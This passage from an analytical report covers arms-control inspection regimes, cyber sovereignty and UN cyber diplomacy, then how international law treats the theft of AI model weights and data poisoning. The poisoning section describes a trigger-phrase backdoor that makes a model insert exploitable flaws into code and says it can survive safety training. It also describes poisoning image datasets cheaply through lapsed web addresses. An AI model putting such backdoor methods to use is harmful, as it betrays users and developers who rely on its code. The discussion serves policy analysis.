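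Countries with large civil nuclear industries negotiated limits on inspections. West Germany and Japan in particular feared that inspectors would pass commercial secrets to competitors, and that the treaty would burden their plants but not American and Soviet ones. The model agreement of 1971 therefore restricts routine inspections to agreed "strategic points" in declared facilities. It also lets a state object to individual inspectors. The Agency must protect commercial secrets and avoid hampering economic development. The Security Council repeated both obligations in its 2015 text on Iran's nuclear programme, which the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026) reprints.

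The limits on inspection helped Iraq hide a weapons programme, which inspectors discovered after the Gulf War of 1991. Part of the programme was in buildings at a research centre that the IAEA had been visiting routinely, but the agreement gave its inspectors no routine right to enter those buildings.

The Agency responded with the Model Additional Protocol of 1997, which a state may add to its safeguards agreement. A state that does so must describe every building on its nuclear sites. It must also report its research on the nuclear fuel cycle and its manufacture and export of sensitive equipment (NTI, 2021). It has to give inspectors multiple-entry visas valid for at least a year, so that it cannot delay a visit by holding up a visa. Inspectors can ask to see a location with 24 hours' notice, or as little as two hours if they are already on the site, and can take environmental samples.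 The state may still protect secrets as long as inspectors can resolve the question they came to answer.

The protocol lets inspectors eventually conclude that a state has no undeclared material, and not only that the material it declared is still in peaceful use. They call this the broader conclusion. The EU (2026) told the IAEA's board in June that the Agency had drawn it for 75 states and was still evaluating 63 others that had both agreements in force.

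On 30 June 2025, 191 states had safeguards agreements in force, and 144 of them also had additional protocols, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025). Only three parties to the NPT still lacked the comprehensive agreement that the treaty requires. Two of them, Guinea and Somalia, brought both a comprehensive agreement and an additional protocol into force in 2026. Inspection is a daily intrusion. In 2025 the Agency carried out nearly 3,000 verifications in the field, maintained nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras and checked more than 24,000 seals, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026).

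These totals include some very light arrangements. States with little or no nuclear material can sign a small quantities protocol, which suspends most of the routine checks. Under the original version, the state does not have to submit an initial inventory, and the IAEA cannot verify anything on site. Thirteen states still had that version in mid-2025, and the IAEA no longer draws safeguards conclusions about them.

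The additional protocol is voluntary, and some of the states that have refused it have substantial nuclear industries. Brazil argues that it should not have to accept more inspection while the nuclear powers keep their weapons, and it guards its enrichment technology closely. However, Brazil and Argentina have inspected each other's nuclear plants since the early 1990s. Egypt justifies its refusal by pointing to Israel, which has stayed outside the NPT.

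The largest exemption is written into the NPT itself, under which the five recognised nuclear powers (the same five that hold vetoes in the Security Council) need not accept safeguards at all. They have volunteered some civilian facilities for inspection, and their additional protocols differ a good deal from the model. India, Israel and Pakistan, which never joined the NPT, accept inspection only of particular listed items, according to the IAEA's overview of its legal agreements. Supporters of sovereign equality can fairly complain that the most intrusive inspections fall on the countries without nuclear weapons. But those countries agreed to the arrangement, and many had good reason to want their neighbours inspected.

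The IAEA inspects some states more closely than others, even when they are under the same rules. It estimates how long each technical route to a bomb would take in each country and concentrates on those that would take two years or less. The IAEA says this allows it to "differentiate between States without discrimination". A state with an enrichment plant may disagree, but the difference depends on what a state has built, not on its alliances.

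### The promise in Article IV

Governments without nuclear weapons wanted something in return for renouncing them and opening their industries to inspection. The NPT therefore commits all parties, including the nuclear powers, to negotiate on disarmament (Article VI). It also recognises an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and commits all parties to facilitate "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information, with attention to the needs of developing countries (Article IV). The IAEA is responsible both for spreading the benefits of atomic energy and for preventing its military use. Its safeguards document of 1965, reprinted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026), begins with the first of these tasks.

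Much of the developing world thinks the richer countries have not kept their side of the bargain, which *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks* (Stauffacher, 2026) calls "widely seen in the Global South as under-delivered". The usual evidence is the Nuclear Suppliers Group, an association of exporting countries that formed after India's 1974 nuclear test and restricts sales of the most sensitive technology. Its main condition of supply is that buyers open all their nuclear facilities to inspection. In 2008 it exempted India, which had never joined the NPT and kept its weapons. Countries that had accepted full inspection saw a state that had refused it get civilian nuclear trade on better terms.

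Exporters answer that Article IV does not oblige anyone to sell a particular item, and that the right it recognises applies only to states that keep their promise not to acquire weapons. They can also point to the IAEA, which has helped many poor countries with radiotherapy, crop research and nuclear training, and to South Korea, which built a nuclear export industry on imported technology. The complaint is strongest about enrichment and reprocessing, which suppliers hold back because the same plants can make material for bombs.

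The treaty's wording favours the exporters. Article III is carried out through an agreement with accounts, seals and inspectors, but nobody measures "the fullest possible exchange" promised in Article IV. A developing country can therefore be found in breach of its obligations, but it would struggle to prove that a rich country had broken its own. Stauffacher, who proposes a similar exchange for AI, concludes that access must be "real, funded, and early" for anyone to believe in it.

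### Challenge inspections of chemical sites

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which entered into force in 1997 and now has 193 parties, binds every member equally. Unlike the nuclear rules, it allows no group of states to keep the weapons. Members declare their stocks and relevant factories, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) makes routine visits. It planned about 200 inspections of industrial plants for each of 2024 and 2025.

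Article IX adds challenge inspections. Any member that suspects another of cheating can ask the OPCW to inspect any place on the other's territory, declared or not, and the accused state has no right to refuse. The OPCW's Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote within twelve hours to reject the request as frivolous, abusive or clearly beyond the treaty's scope. A single ally therefore can't block an inspection the way a permanent member of the Security Council can block a resolution with its veto.

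The United States first proposed inspections of this kind in 1984, in sweeping terms, when few people expected the Soviet Union to agree. The Soviet Union accepted the idea in 1987. The United States then had to consider what foreign inspectors might learn in its own aircraft factories and intelligence buildings, and it began to back away from its proposal. Britain had been running practice inspections at its own military sites to find out how much a team could see without learning anything secret. Those trials helped produce the compromise that diplomats call managed access.

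Suppose chemical weapons inspectors arrive at a factory that builds secret military aircraft. The host may put away papers, cover the aircraft with sheets and log off the computers. It may set the sampling equipment to report only whether listed chemicals are present, so that the results do not reveal what else the plant uses. If there are too many sensitive rooms, the inspectors choose some at random. In return, the host must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that whatever it keeps hidden has nothing to do with chemical weapons. This is harder to do for a sealed room with heavy ventilation than for a covered object the size of a fighter jet.

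The host also gets at least twelve hours' warning before the team lands, and can then take up to 108 hours (four and a half days) to let the inspectors inside the final perimeter. The host could remove much equipment from a building in that time, but inspectors may monitor the exits while they wait, and traces of nerve agents can persist in soil and paint. Some governments wanted more protection. The American law that implements the Convention lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds and forbids sending samples abroad for analysis. Both provisions are hard to reconcile with the treaty, and other members could copy them.

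No state is publicly known to have requested a challenge inspection since the Chemical Weapons Convention entered into force. The OPCW stays ready to conduct one because its members have repeatedly told it to (OPCW, 2025). *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the United States and its allies should have requested one under Article IX after the attack on Douma in April 2018, instead of launching air strikes a week later.

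Several things could explain why no government has requested a challenge inspection. A government that makes a request may have to reveal how it came by its suspicions, and it invites a request in return. If the inspectors find nothing, the accused state can claim to be innocent. In Syria, members also had other means of investigation, including a special OPCW fact-finding mission that began work in 2014. The possibility of a challenge may have deterred some cheating, but there is little evidence either way because nobody has used the power. The Convention does show that nearly every government in the world was willing to give up its right to refuse an inspection, as long as it could cover sensitive equipment such as aircraft.

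### The biological weapons protocol

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans a whole class of weapons but has no inspectors. A member that suspects another can complain to the Security Council, where the accused or its ally may hold a veto. The Soviet Union joined and then ran a secret biological weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

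From 1995, negotiators spent more than six years on a protocol to fill the gap. The chairman's draft of March 2001 would have required states to declare their main biodefence programmes, high-security laboratories and vaccine plants. A new organisation would have sent teams to randomly chosen declared sites and investigated suspected violations, with managed access rules modelled on those in the chemical treaty. The draft also promised more technical cooperation for developing countries.

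On 25 July 2001 the United States rejected the draft inspection protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention and said that redrafting could not fix it. American officials argued that inspection visits would endanger trade secrets in the world's largest pharmaceutical industry and expose weaknesses in the country's defences against germ warfare. They also objected to pressure from Iran, China and others to loosen export controls on biological equipment. Their most serious argument was that the system would not catch violators. A vaccine plant and a weapons plant can use the same fermenters, a small quantity of bacteria can be grown into a large one, and a guilty state could sterilise the equipment before inspectors arrived.

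Supporters replied that inspectors would not need to find the germs, because they could look for inconsistencies, such as a vaccine factory with no vaccine to sell. A cheating state, they argued, would at least have had to maintain an expensive cover story. Many of America's allies agreed and wanted to finish the text. Their suspicion that Washington had something to protect grew that September, when the *New York Times* revealed that the CIA had built and tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomb. American officials called the work defensive, but inspectors would certainly have questioned it.

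The United States barely mentioned sovereignty when it refused, unlike the Soviet Union in 1946. But in both cases a powerful state concluded that outsiders would learn or control too much and that its rivals could still cheat. In 2022 the members set up a working group that returned to verification, and in September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the Convention with an AI verification system.

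### What the accepted regimes share

The nuclear and chemical regimes, which states accepted, both give inspectors something definite to look for. Inspectors can weigh uranium, or test a wall for nerve agent and its breakdown products. The draft biological weapons protocol had no equivalent, and this difference is probably the most useful lesson for anyone who wants to inspect AI data centres. Ownership also mattered, because nuclear and chemical inspectors check facilities that belong to someone else, whereas the authority proposed in the Baruch Plan would have taken them over.

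Both successes also protected secrets and offered a share of the benefits, but these features do not fully explain why they succeeded. The biological draft offered both and failed, and so did Baruch's plan, which promised to share the benefits of atomic energy. The penalty for staying outside may explain more. Members of the chemical treaty may not sell certain chemicals to countries that have not joined, and the American chemical industry lobbied for ratification because it did not want to lose those sales. The drug companies had no such reason to support the biological protocol, and their main American trade association was hostile to much of it.

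Another possible explanation, though a cruder one, is that powerful states accept inspection when it mostly affects others or concerns weapons they no longer want. The United States wanted the nuclear and chemical regimes, while in each of the two failures one of the strongest states was opposed. The United States had already decided to destroy its chemical weapons by the time it accepted chemical inspections, and the NPT let it keep its nuclear ones.

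Four cases are not enough to show which of these explanations is right. There are more possible causes than cases, and the cases are not independent, since negotiators of later treaties borrowed from earlier ones. The chemical treaty and the additional protocol both date from the 1990s, when the end of the Cold War made many kinds of agreement easier.

A fifth case does count against the cruder explanation. In the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the United States and the Soviet Union gave up modern weapons that both had recently deployed. Each admitted the other's inspectors to its missile bases and let them keep a permanent watch outside one of its factories. The Soviet government had for four decades described such inspections as interference or espionage, but it agreed to them when they were reciprocal and covered only a short list of sites and missiles that both sides had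 declared.

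## How has the principle shaped rules for the internet and state hacking?

Foreign news, software and hackers enter a country without its government's agreement, unlike treaty inspectors, because engineers designed the internet to send data along any working route, regardless of borders. Since 1998, governments have argued at the UN about how far a state may control that traffic and what it may do inside another state's networks.

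### Cyber sovereignty and the multi-stakeholder model

China calls its position cyber sovereignty, meaning that a state has the same authority over the networks and data on its territory as over the territory itself. The fullest Chinese account, *Sovereignty in Cyberspace*, comes from Wuhan University and other universities and think tanks, not from the government. It defines the idea as a state's "internal supremacy and external independence" over cyber infrastructure, entities, behaviour and data within its borders. Under this definition, each state may choose its own internet policies, police its own networks and take an equal part in making international rules. The text also gives states a duty not to enter another state's networks without permission, spy on them, steal from them or use them to support separatists.

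Official statements are shorter but similar. *An Analysis of the International Code of Conduct for Information Security* (McKune, 2015) quotes a Chinese government statement that every state may make internet policy to suit its national conditions and that no country may use the internet to interfere in another's internal affairs. In its 2021 position, reprinted by CCDCOE, China says states must not "intervene" in one another's survival, security or development online, and does not mention coercion. The universities' English text contains almost the same sentence but uses "interfere".

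The United States and its allies have defended the multi-stakeholder model, in which companies, engineers, civil society groups and governments share the decisions. ICANN, a non-profit in California, coordinates the internet's names and numerical addresses, and volunteer engineers write most of the technical standards. Supporters say this arrangement made the internet grow and keeps censors away from its shared parts. Russia, China and many developing countries reply that it favours the West, because ICANN and the largest internet companies are American. They had a good point until 2016, because ICANN managed the top of the address system under a contract with the US government. A group of telecommunications authorities from former Soviet states made much the same complaint ahead of a UN review in 2025, according to CircleID's *RCC Pushes for State-Led Internet Governance Ahead of WSIS+20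 Review*.

Neither side denies that a state may regulate the networks in its own territory. They disagree about who should run the shared parts of the internet and whether information from abroad can be interference.

### The codes of conduct

Russia put information security on the UN's agenda in 1998. The following year it proposed principles aimed at, among other threats, the use of information to undermine another state's political, economic and social system. The proposal made little progress at the UN, but McKune describes how it gained support in the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a regional security body that then consisted of China, Russia and four Central Asian states. Its members signed an agreement on information security in 2009.

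Two years later China, Russia, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan proposed a voluntary code to the UN in the United Nations' *Letter dated 12 September 2011 from the Permanent Representatives* (2011). States that joined would help curb information that incited terrorism, secession or extremism, or that undermined other countries' stability or their "spiritual and cultural environment". They would respect freedom of information as long as people complied with national law. A pledge on supply chains committed them to try to stop others from using their hold on core technologies to undermine a country's independent control of its own systems. Governments now have the same worry about AI chips.

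All six members of the organisation sponsored a revised code in January 2015. McKune's line-by-line comparison with the earlier version shows that the sponsors dropped the phrase about the spiritual and cultural environment and replaced the reference to national law with one to the main UN treaty on civil and political rights. They also added a pledge not to use networks to interfere in other states' internal affairs "with the aim of undermining their political, economic and social stability". This pledge is narrower than the diplomatic stance, because ordinary criticism usually has no such aim, but wider than the legal rule, because it does not require coercion.

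McKune objects that the revised code quotes the treaty's permitted restrictions on speech at length but leaves out the right to privacy. Willmer points out that the sponsors regard non-intervention as binding law, yet their code makes respecting it voluntary.

The General Assembly adopted neither version of the code, and neither committed anyone to curb foreign information. A UN expert group only "noted" the 2015 proposal in a report available from the UN's Cyber Policy Portal. The sponsors could still cite the text, as China has often done when others accused it of hacking.

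### The split in Dubai

In December 2012 the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecommunications, hosted delegates from 151 states in Dubai to revise a 1988 treaty on the subject. The Russian Federation's *Proposals for the Work of the Conference* (2012) would have extended the treaty to the internet. Russia borrowed an agreed UN definition of internet governance that gives companies and civil society a role, but proposed that states have a "sovereign right" to set internet policy and to regulate the "national Internet segment". It also wanted states to have equal rights to manage internet names and addresses, which would have moved this work from ICANN towards governments.

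China, Saudi Arabia, Algeria, Sudan, Bahrain, Iraq and the United Arab Emirates co-signed a later version of Russia's proposal, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Resubmits Internet Control Proposal*. The sponsors withdrew it during the conference, according to Talking Points Memo's *Russia, China Withdraw Internet Governance Proposal From U.N. Conference* (2012). The remaining text was much milder. ITU's *Conference concludes in Dubai* quotes a preamble that fully recognises each state's sovereign right to regulate its telecommunications, as the 1988 treaty already had, and a clause that excludes content from the treaty. Delegates moved the internet into a separate, non-binding resolution, which was still disputed. The chairman asked for a "sense of the room", looked at the raised name plates and declared the resolution adopted, although the ITU normally works by consensus. New Zealand,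 Sweden and Spain protested, according to IP-Watch's *WCIT Split After Split Vote On Internet Governance Resolution* (2012).

The United States refused to sign the treaty. Its chief delegate, Kramer (2012), argued in *US Ambassador Kramer's Remarks on the WCIT* that even a clause on spam would enable censorship, because a government has to inspect the content of messages to filter spam. The argument is weaker than it sounds, because governments can censor without a treaty. Kramer conceded as much, telling reporters that under the treaty "countries can do whatever they want to do in their own country". The American concern was more about legitimacy. Once a UN agency had dealt with internet governance, even in a non-binding resolution, governments could cite the precedent.

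Another dispute in Dubai reversed the usual roles. Western states wanted the treaty to mention human rights, and other states wanted it to recognise every member state's right of access to international telecommunication services. One opponent of this clause objected that human rights "are for individuals, not for States", but the conference voted to include it. Countries under American sanctions had an obvious interest in the clause, though a right of access to services is close to the opposite of non-interference.

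Eighty-nine states signed the treaty and 55 did not. Supporters of state control could claim a majority, and the ITU's secretary-general noted that most of the people not yet online lived in the signatory states. But the supporters had not won control of internet names and addresses. Sovereignty also protected the states that did not sign. They could continue under the 1988 rules, because a majority cannot bind a state to a treaty it has not accepted.

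### Norms that bind nobody

Western governments showed little interest in Russia's initiative until 2007, when cyberattacks disrupted banks, media and government services in Estonia. From 2004 the UN convened six small groups of government experts. The 2013 group agreed that international law, including the UN Charter, applies to what states do online. The 2015 group listed non-intervention among the rules that apply and drew up eleven voluntary norms of responsible behaviour. The next group ended without agreement in 2017. Russia then started a working group open to every UN member, which confirmed the same general points.

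Governments had therefore agreed that the principle applied, but not on how it applied. Willmer attributes this partly to the dispute over a new cyber treaty. States that want a treaty argue that existing law is too vague, so they have little reason to help make it clearer. Western states oppose one, partly because they fear it would cast doubt on any existing law it left out. Many governments also lack the lawyers to work out a detailed position. In *The future of international law in cyberspace needs more diverse voices*, Khotcholava (2026) counts only 37 states that have published a position.

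Voluntary norms were easier to agree on. The experts' 2021 report has about a page and a half on law and eight and a half on norms. Some of the norms repeat law that already binds states, so a government can cite them as proof that no such law exists. One norm asks states not to knowingly let others use their territory for wrongful cyber operations. The International Court of Justice recognised a similar duty, known as due diligence, in 1949. Britain argued in 2021 that because states had called the norm non-binding, no specific rule of due diligence in cyberspace had yet formed. The African Union, in the position that CCDCOE reprints, treats due diligence as an obligation that follows from sovereignty.

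### The Cybercrime Convention

Russia initiated the negotiations for the UN Convention against Cybercrime, which opened for signature in Hanoi in October 2025. A year later a Russian official counted 95 signatories, according to Sputnik Việt Nam's *95 quốc gia đã ký Công ước LHQ về tội phạm mạng* (2026). Russia had wanted the treaty to cover extremism, subversion and discrediting the authorities, but it deals mainly with crimes such as hacking and fraud, as Meduza's *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against 'extremism'* explains. The Russian government plans to ratify it with reservations.

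Article 5 of the *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime* (Council of the EU, 2025), headed "Protection of sovereignty", requires states to carry out their obligations consistently with sovereign equality, territorial integrity and "non-intervention in the domestic affairs of other States". It also says that the treaty does not entitle a state to perform functions on another state's territory that the other state's law reserves for its own authorities. The treaty therefore gives a detective in Brazil no right to log in to a server in Thailand and take records from it, and the detective normally has to ask the Thai authorities for them.

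The article is less of a victory for cyber sovereignty than its heading suggests. Russia's 2021 draft, in a translation from Kommersant, had a very similar article, but so do the UN treaties on organised crime (2000) and corruption (2003), which Western states had long accepted. The next article rules out any reading of the treaty that permits the suppression of human rights, including free expression. The principle kept foreign police out of a state's territory without giving governments a new power over content.

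States have since argued about procedure. Anjum and Abdalla (2026), in *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?*, report that in January 2026 states failed to agree on rules for meetings of the treaty's parties. They disagreed mostly about outside participants, and some proposals would restrict references to the situation in particular countries. A strict version would let a human rights group attend a meeting about the treaty but not name a government that used it against journalists. This would make the broad diplomatic stance a rule of procedure. States will meet in January 2027 to consider negotiating a protocol to the convention, and Propp (2026), in *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse*, expects Russia to use the meeting to press again for control of information.

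### The Global Mechanism

The working group's last report, in July 2025, set up a permanent body to continue the talks, as CADE's *OEWG 2021-2025 adopts its Final Report* describes. Diplomats call it the Global Mechanism, and it works in five-year cycles. It held its first substantive session in New York from 20 to 24 July 2026. It has two thematic groups, one on threats and one on helping states build their capacities, and both are due to meet for the first time on 7 December 2026.

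All decisions of the UN Global Mechanism need consensus, so any member can block one. This strongly protects sovereign equality, but it makes it hard for a state to introduce anything new. At the July session Russia again called for legally binding agreements, which any Western government can block, according to NAMIB's *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026), a Russian account of the meeting. The United States opposed a separate thematic group on international law, so there is still no standing forum where lawyers could work out what non-intervention means for a particular kind of hack.

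States can also veto the participation of outside organisations. EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT Security* reports that 92 organisations applied to take part and that states blocked 50 of them. A single state could block an applicant without giving a reason. Many of the excluded organisations run networks or study attacks on them. *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security*, a summary from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), reports that some states defended the objections as a way to keep politics out of the discussion. They also pointed out that everyone had agreed to the procedure. The multi-stakeholder model still largely governs the technical running of the internet, but states decide which outside organisations may join UN discussions of its security.

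### Hacking that coerces nobody

In much state hacking, the intruders copy files and leave the target's systems working normally. They demand nothing and take over no decision, so their actions rarely meet the coercion test. But a state can also break the law without coercing anyone. Sending agents into a foreign uranium plant without permission, for example, breaches the host's sovereignty. Governments disagree about whether logging in to the plant's computers from abroad does too.

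Kurosaki (2026), in *The AI Sovereignty Paradox*, sorts states' positions on whether hacking violates sovereignty into three camps. For France and the African Union, any unauthorised access by a state to computer systems on another's territory violates sovereignty, whatever its effects. The Tallinn Manual, Japan and most Western states accept that sovereignty is a separate rule, but they look for physical damage, a loss of functionality or interference with an inherently governmental function, such as holding an election. Britain does not accept that such a rule yet exists for cyberspace and relies on non-intervention instead. The United States has said only that a cyber operation may be unlawful "in certain circumstances", without committing itself to a separate rule of sovereignty. All these positions concern access by states, and AI agents that break into foreign systems without anyone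 intending it raise further questions.

Kurosaki, a Japanese professor of international law, explains the pattern as a trade-off: a strict rule protects a state's own networks but also restricts its own hackers. British and American intelligence agencies are very good at entering foreign systems without damaging them, and a strict rule would make much of that work unlawful. African states have mostly been targets and have less to lose from such a rule. Japan falls between these groups, and has recently authorised its own agencies to enter and disable foreign systems used in attacks. The explanation fits most of these states well, but it fits France less well, since France has an offensive cyber force and still takes the strict view.

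### Stealing model weights

Suppose a foreign intelligence service uses a stolen password to get into an AI company's servers and copies the weights of its best model. The company's own copy runs as before, and nobody notices the theft for three months. The thieves can now run the model, remove the safeguards trained into it and pass it on, and the company cannot recall it.

If the servers are in Paris or Nairobi, the French or Kenyan government can claim that the login itself broke international law. It can demand an apology or compensation. It may also take countermeasures, which are otherwise unlawful acts that the law allows, within limits, in response to another state's breach.

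If the servers are in Tokyo, Japan has a harder case because nothing is damaged, the model still functions, and a private company's product is not a function of government. Some scholars think any harm that is more than trivial is enough. Kurosaki suggests that a state's own export controls on model weights are evidence that their loss is not trivial. The United States imposed the first such control in January 2025 but withdrew it that May, which weakens the evidence.

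In the London case, the British government would have to show coercion, but the thieves have not compelled it to do anything. Britain could use the broader definition of coercion as a loss of control and argue that the theft defeated its decision about who may hold such models. But every theft of a state secret defeats a decision to keep it secret, so this argument would make nearly all spying unlawful intervention, a position Britain does not want to take.

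The United States takes much the same position but has left itself more room to change it. Even without a breach of international law, a state may respond with retorsion, meaning unfriendly but lawful steps such as sanctions or the expulsion of diplomats.

The usual reply is that states have always spied and that international law does not forbid it. In 2015 hackers took background-check records on more than 21 million people from the US government's personnel office. American officials suspected China, but a former director of the CIA and the National Security Agency called the theft "honorable espionage work". Kurosaki thinks that attitude is harder to maintain about the theft of model weights, because the personnel records were information about American capabilities, whereas a model is itself a capability. This is a real difference, but one of degree. Someone who steals aircraft designs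 also gains much of a capability but must still build the aircraft, while someone who steals model weights needs only suitable computers.

### Poisoning training data

Data poisoning means corrupting the data a model learns from. For example, a foreign intelligence service could alter part of a training set so that the model writes secure code until it meets a certain phrase, then inserts a flaw the service knows how to exploit. Kurosaki cites research showing that such hidden behaviour can survive standard safety training, which may even conceal it.

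France could complain as soon as it discovered that the service had broken into the computers that held the data. Japan could argue that the hidden flaw impaired the model's functionality from the start, but it could not easily prove this until someone used the phrase, perhaps years later. By then many other people would have handled the data and the model. If a tax office relied on the model and it began to misjudge returns, Japan could point to interference with a governmental function. Britain would still have to show that the operation had taken away its control over a decision. Corrupting a company's data does not do that, though corrupting a model that a minister relies on to make decisions conceivably might.

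Kurosaki concludes that only the strict rule protects a state at the moment of intrusion. This is right when there is an intrusion, but some data can be poisoned without one. Researchers found that for about $60 they could have corrupted a small part of several widely used image collections. Those collections are lists of web addresses, and some of the addresses had lapsed, so anyone could buy them and put up different pictures. A foreign service that did this would not have entered any system without permission, and even France would struggle to call it unauthorised access.

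The Cybercrime Convention does not fill these gaps. It requires its parties to criminalise unauthorised access (Article 7) and altering data "without right" (Article 9). A hacker who stole weights would therefore be committing a crime in every country that implemented the treaty, but someone who buys a website and changes its pictures is probably not altering data without right. The treaty also deals with individuals and does not prohibit a state's intelligence service from entering foreign networks.

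### Why the old position has become awkward

Governments that wanted freedom to hack now own or host technology they want to protect. Britain's AI plan describes computing infrastructure as "critical strategic assets". In June 2026 an American executive order told federal agencies to prioritise the cyber defence of AI systems. In the American-led Pax Silica declaration, which had 24 signatories by July 2026, governments promise to protect sensitive technologies from "undue access, influence, or control". Many more states are working on sovereign AI, which means building, running or controlling AI without depending on foreign suppliers. All of these states have a reason to want legal rules against foreign hacking as well as technical defences.

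Kurosaki reads these policies as implying that stealing weights or poisoning data is wrongful, but the American and British legal positions do not support that claim. In 2023, for instance, Britain hosted a trial in which British, American and Australian drones shared AI models and retrained them in flight. If an adversary had secretly copied or corrupted that data, Britain would have had no clear basis for calling the intrusion a violation of its sovereignty, and therefore no clear basis for countermeasures.

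The practical loss is smaller than it may seem. The United States has indicted and sanctioned foreign hackers since 2014 without agreement among international lawyers, and a strict rule would not by itself have stopped any of those hackers. But the United States lacks a shared finding that the law has been broken, which allies would need to go beyond sanctions together. It could announce a stricter position at any time, but other states would then hold American agencies to the same rule.

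### What China and Russia do

China and Russia have been the most vocal defenders of sovereignty online, but other governments accuse both of repeatedly violating it. Xi Jinping said in 2015 that no country should engage in or support cyber activities that undermine another's security. That same year, American officials suspected China of stealing US government personnel records, which China denied. More recently, a group known as Volt Typhoon, which the United States links to China, hid inside American power, water and transport networks, apparently to prepare for a conflict. Britain and the United States attributed the SolarWinds intrusion, in which hackers reached government networks through a tampered software update, to Russia's foreign intelligence service. Russia denied responsibility.

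Their critics also spy on foreign networks. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency, revealed how widely the United States and its closest allies were doing so. McKune thinks the disclosures made Russian and Chinese complaints about American dominance more credible. The United States had not promised to stay out of other countries' networks, so it was less open to charges of hypocrisy, but it also had less reason to complain when others entered its own.

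Kurosaki argues that the gap between what China and Russia say and what they do does not destroy the rule. In the Nicaragua case, the International Court of Justice held that a breach does not weaken a customary rule if the state denies the conduct or offers an excuse for it. The breach would weaken the rule only if the state claimed to be acting lawfully.

The reply is sound, but it assumes that the rule already exists. The Court was discussing how to treat breaches of an established rule, whereas states disagree about whether unauthorised access alone is unlawful. Denials are also ambiguous, because intelligence services deny operations to protect their sources and methods, and would do so even if every lawyer agreed that the operations were legal. Kurosaki's wider claim, that customary law is moving towards the strict rule, rests mostly on statements. The African Union's position is strong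 evidence because the Union speaks for 55 states. But customary law also requires state practice, and states that are able to hack one another still do so.

The strict rule would also make any agreement to limit AI harder to verify, because a state could not lawfully hack a rival's data centre to check whether the rival was training a model it had promised not to train. The state would have to rely on other means, such as satellites, informants or inspectors the rival had agreed to admit.

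## Are conditions on technology aid, exports and market access a form of interference?

In the Nicaragua case, the International Court of Justice also considered economic pressure. Besides arming the contras, the United States had stopped its aid to Nicaragua, cut its import quota for Nicaraguan sugar by 90 per cent and, on 1 May 1985, declared a general trade embargo. Nicaragua conceded that some of these steps were lawful on their own but argued that together they violated the principle of non-intervention. The court rejected this argument in one sentence, without giving reasons.

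The International Court of Justice still found the embargo unlawful, by twelve votes to three, because it breached a 1956 treaty guaranteeing freedom of commerce between the two countries. Leaving the treaty required a year's notice, and the United States gave notice on the day it declared the embargo. The judges explained that a state may stop trading with another whenever it likes unless it has committed itself to continue, and they treated aid as even more voluntary.

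The judges ruled only on the measures in front of them. Cutting a state off from the world's banks might restrict its freedom of choice far more than reducing its sugar quota, so a future court could decide such a case differently. Governments that sue over sanctions have preferred to base their claims on a treaty, as Iran did in 2018 when it sued the United States under a 1955 friendship treaty.

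### Why the General Assembly keeps voting the other way

Large majorities in the UN General Assembly nonetheless condemn economic pressure year after year. In December 2025 the Assembly voted 127 to 14, with 38 abstentions, against using economic measures to coerce developing countries, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts Texts of Its Third, Second, Sixth Committees*. In October 2026 China spoke for 28 states that called such measures interference in internal affairs. Xinhua's *28 countries call for end to unilateral coercive measures at UN* (2026) reports that the states made the same complaint about tariffs.

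These resolutions are not binding, and their wording leaves room for disagreement. In June 2025 the Assembly voted 116 to 51 to create an annual day against "unilateral coercive measures" and to urge states to avoid economic measures "not in accordance with international law". A government that considers its sanctions lawful can argue that this wording does not cover them. The December resolution also opposes measures that no UN body has authorised. On that view only the UN could impose sanctions, and the Security Council's permanent members could veto any against themselves.

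The United Nations' *General Assembly Proclaims 4 December International Day against Unilateral Coercive Measures* records both sides' reasons in the June debate. Eritrea's delegate said sanctions punish millions of people by blocking access to food, medicines and technology. The European Union and the United States defended them as a peaceful response to nuclear proliferation, terrorism and grave abuses. Canada added that several supporters of the text impose sanctions of their own. China's conduct supports Canada's point. It held back Norwegian salmon after the 2010 Nobel Peace Prize, and blocked Lithuanian goods in 2021 after Lithuania let Taiwan open an office under its own name. States can hardly create a customary rule against economic pressure by voting for it while applying such pressure themselves.

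The yearly resolution on the American embargo against Cuba has usually drawn far more support, with 165 votes to seven in 2025. Its target is narrower. Xinhua's *UN votes overwhelmingly against U.S. embargo on Cuba* (2026) notes that it singles out the Helms-Burton Act of 1996, an American law that affects companies in other countries. Governments that use sanctions themselves dislike that foreign reach, and in 1996 the EU passed a law forbidding its companies to comply with the act. Britain said in the June debate that its own sanctions, by contrast, apply only to British persons and dealings with the British economy.

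In October 2026 support for the Cuba resolution fell to 130 votes, with 17 against and 25 abstentions, the weakest result in two decades, according to Global Issues' *Backing for UN call to end Cuba embargo falls to 20-year low* (2026). The United States had increased its pressure on Cuba over the year and had added a fuel embargo. The governments that changed their votes had probably not changed their views of the law, which is a reason to be cautious about treating any of these votes as evidence of what the law is.

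### Chinese technology without political conditions

On a tour of Africa in 1964, Zhou Enlai promised that Chinese aid "never attaches any conditions or asks for any privileges". Chinese officials still describe their technology projects in these terms, and in July 2026 they added another channel, WAICO. The offer appeals to governments that remember the lending programmes of the 1980s, when the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank made loans depend on budget cuts and privatisation. Chinese aid has also improved their bargaining position. In 2017 the economist Diego Hernandez found that the World Bank attached fewer conditions to loans to African countries that received more Chinese aid.

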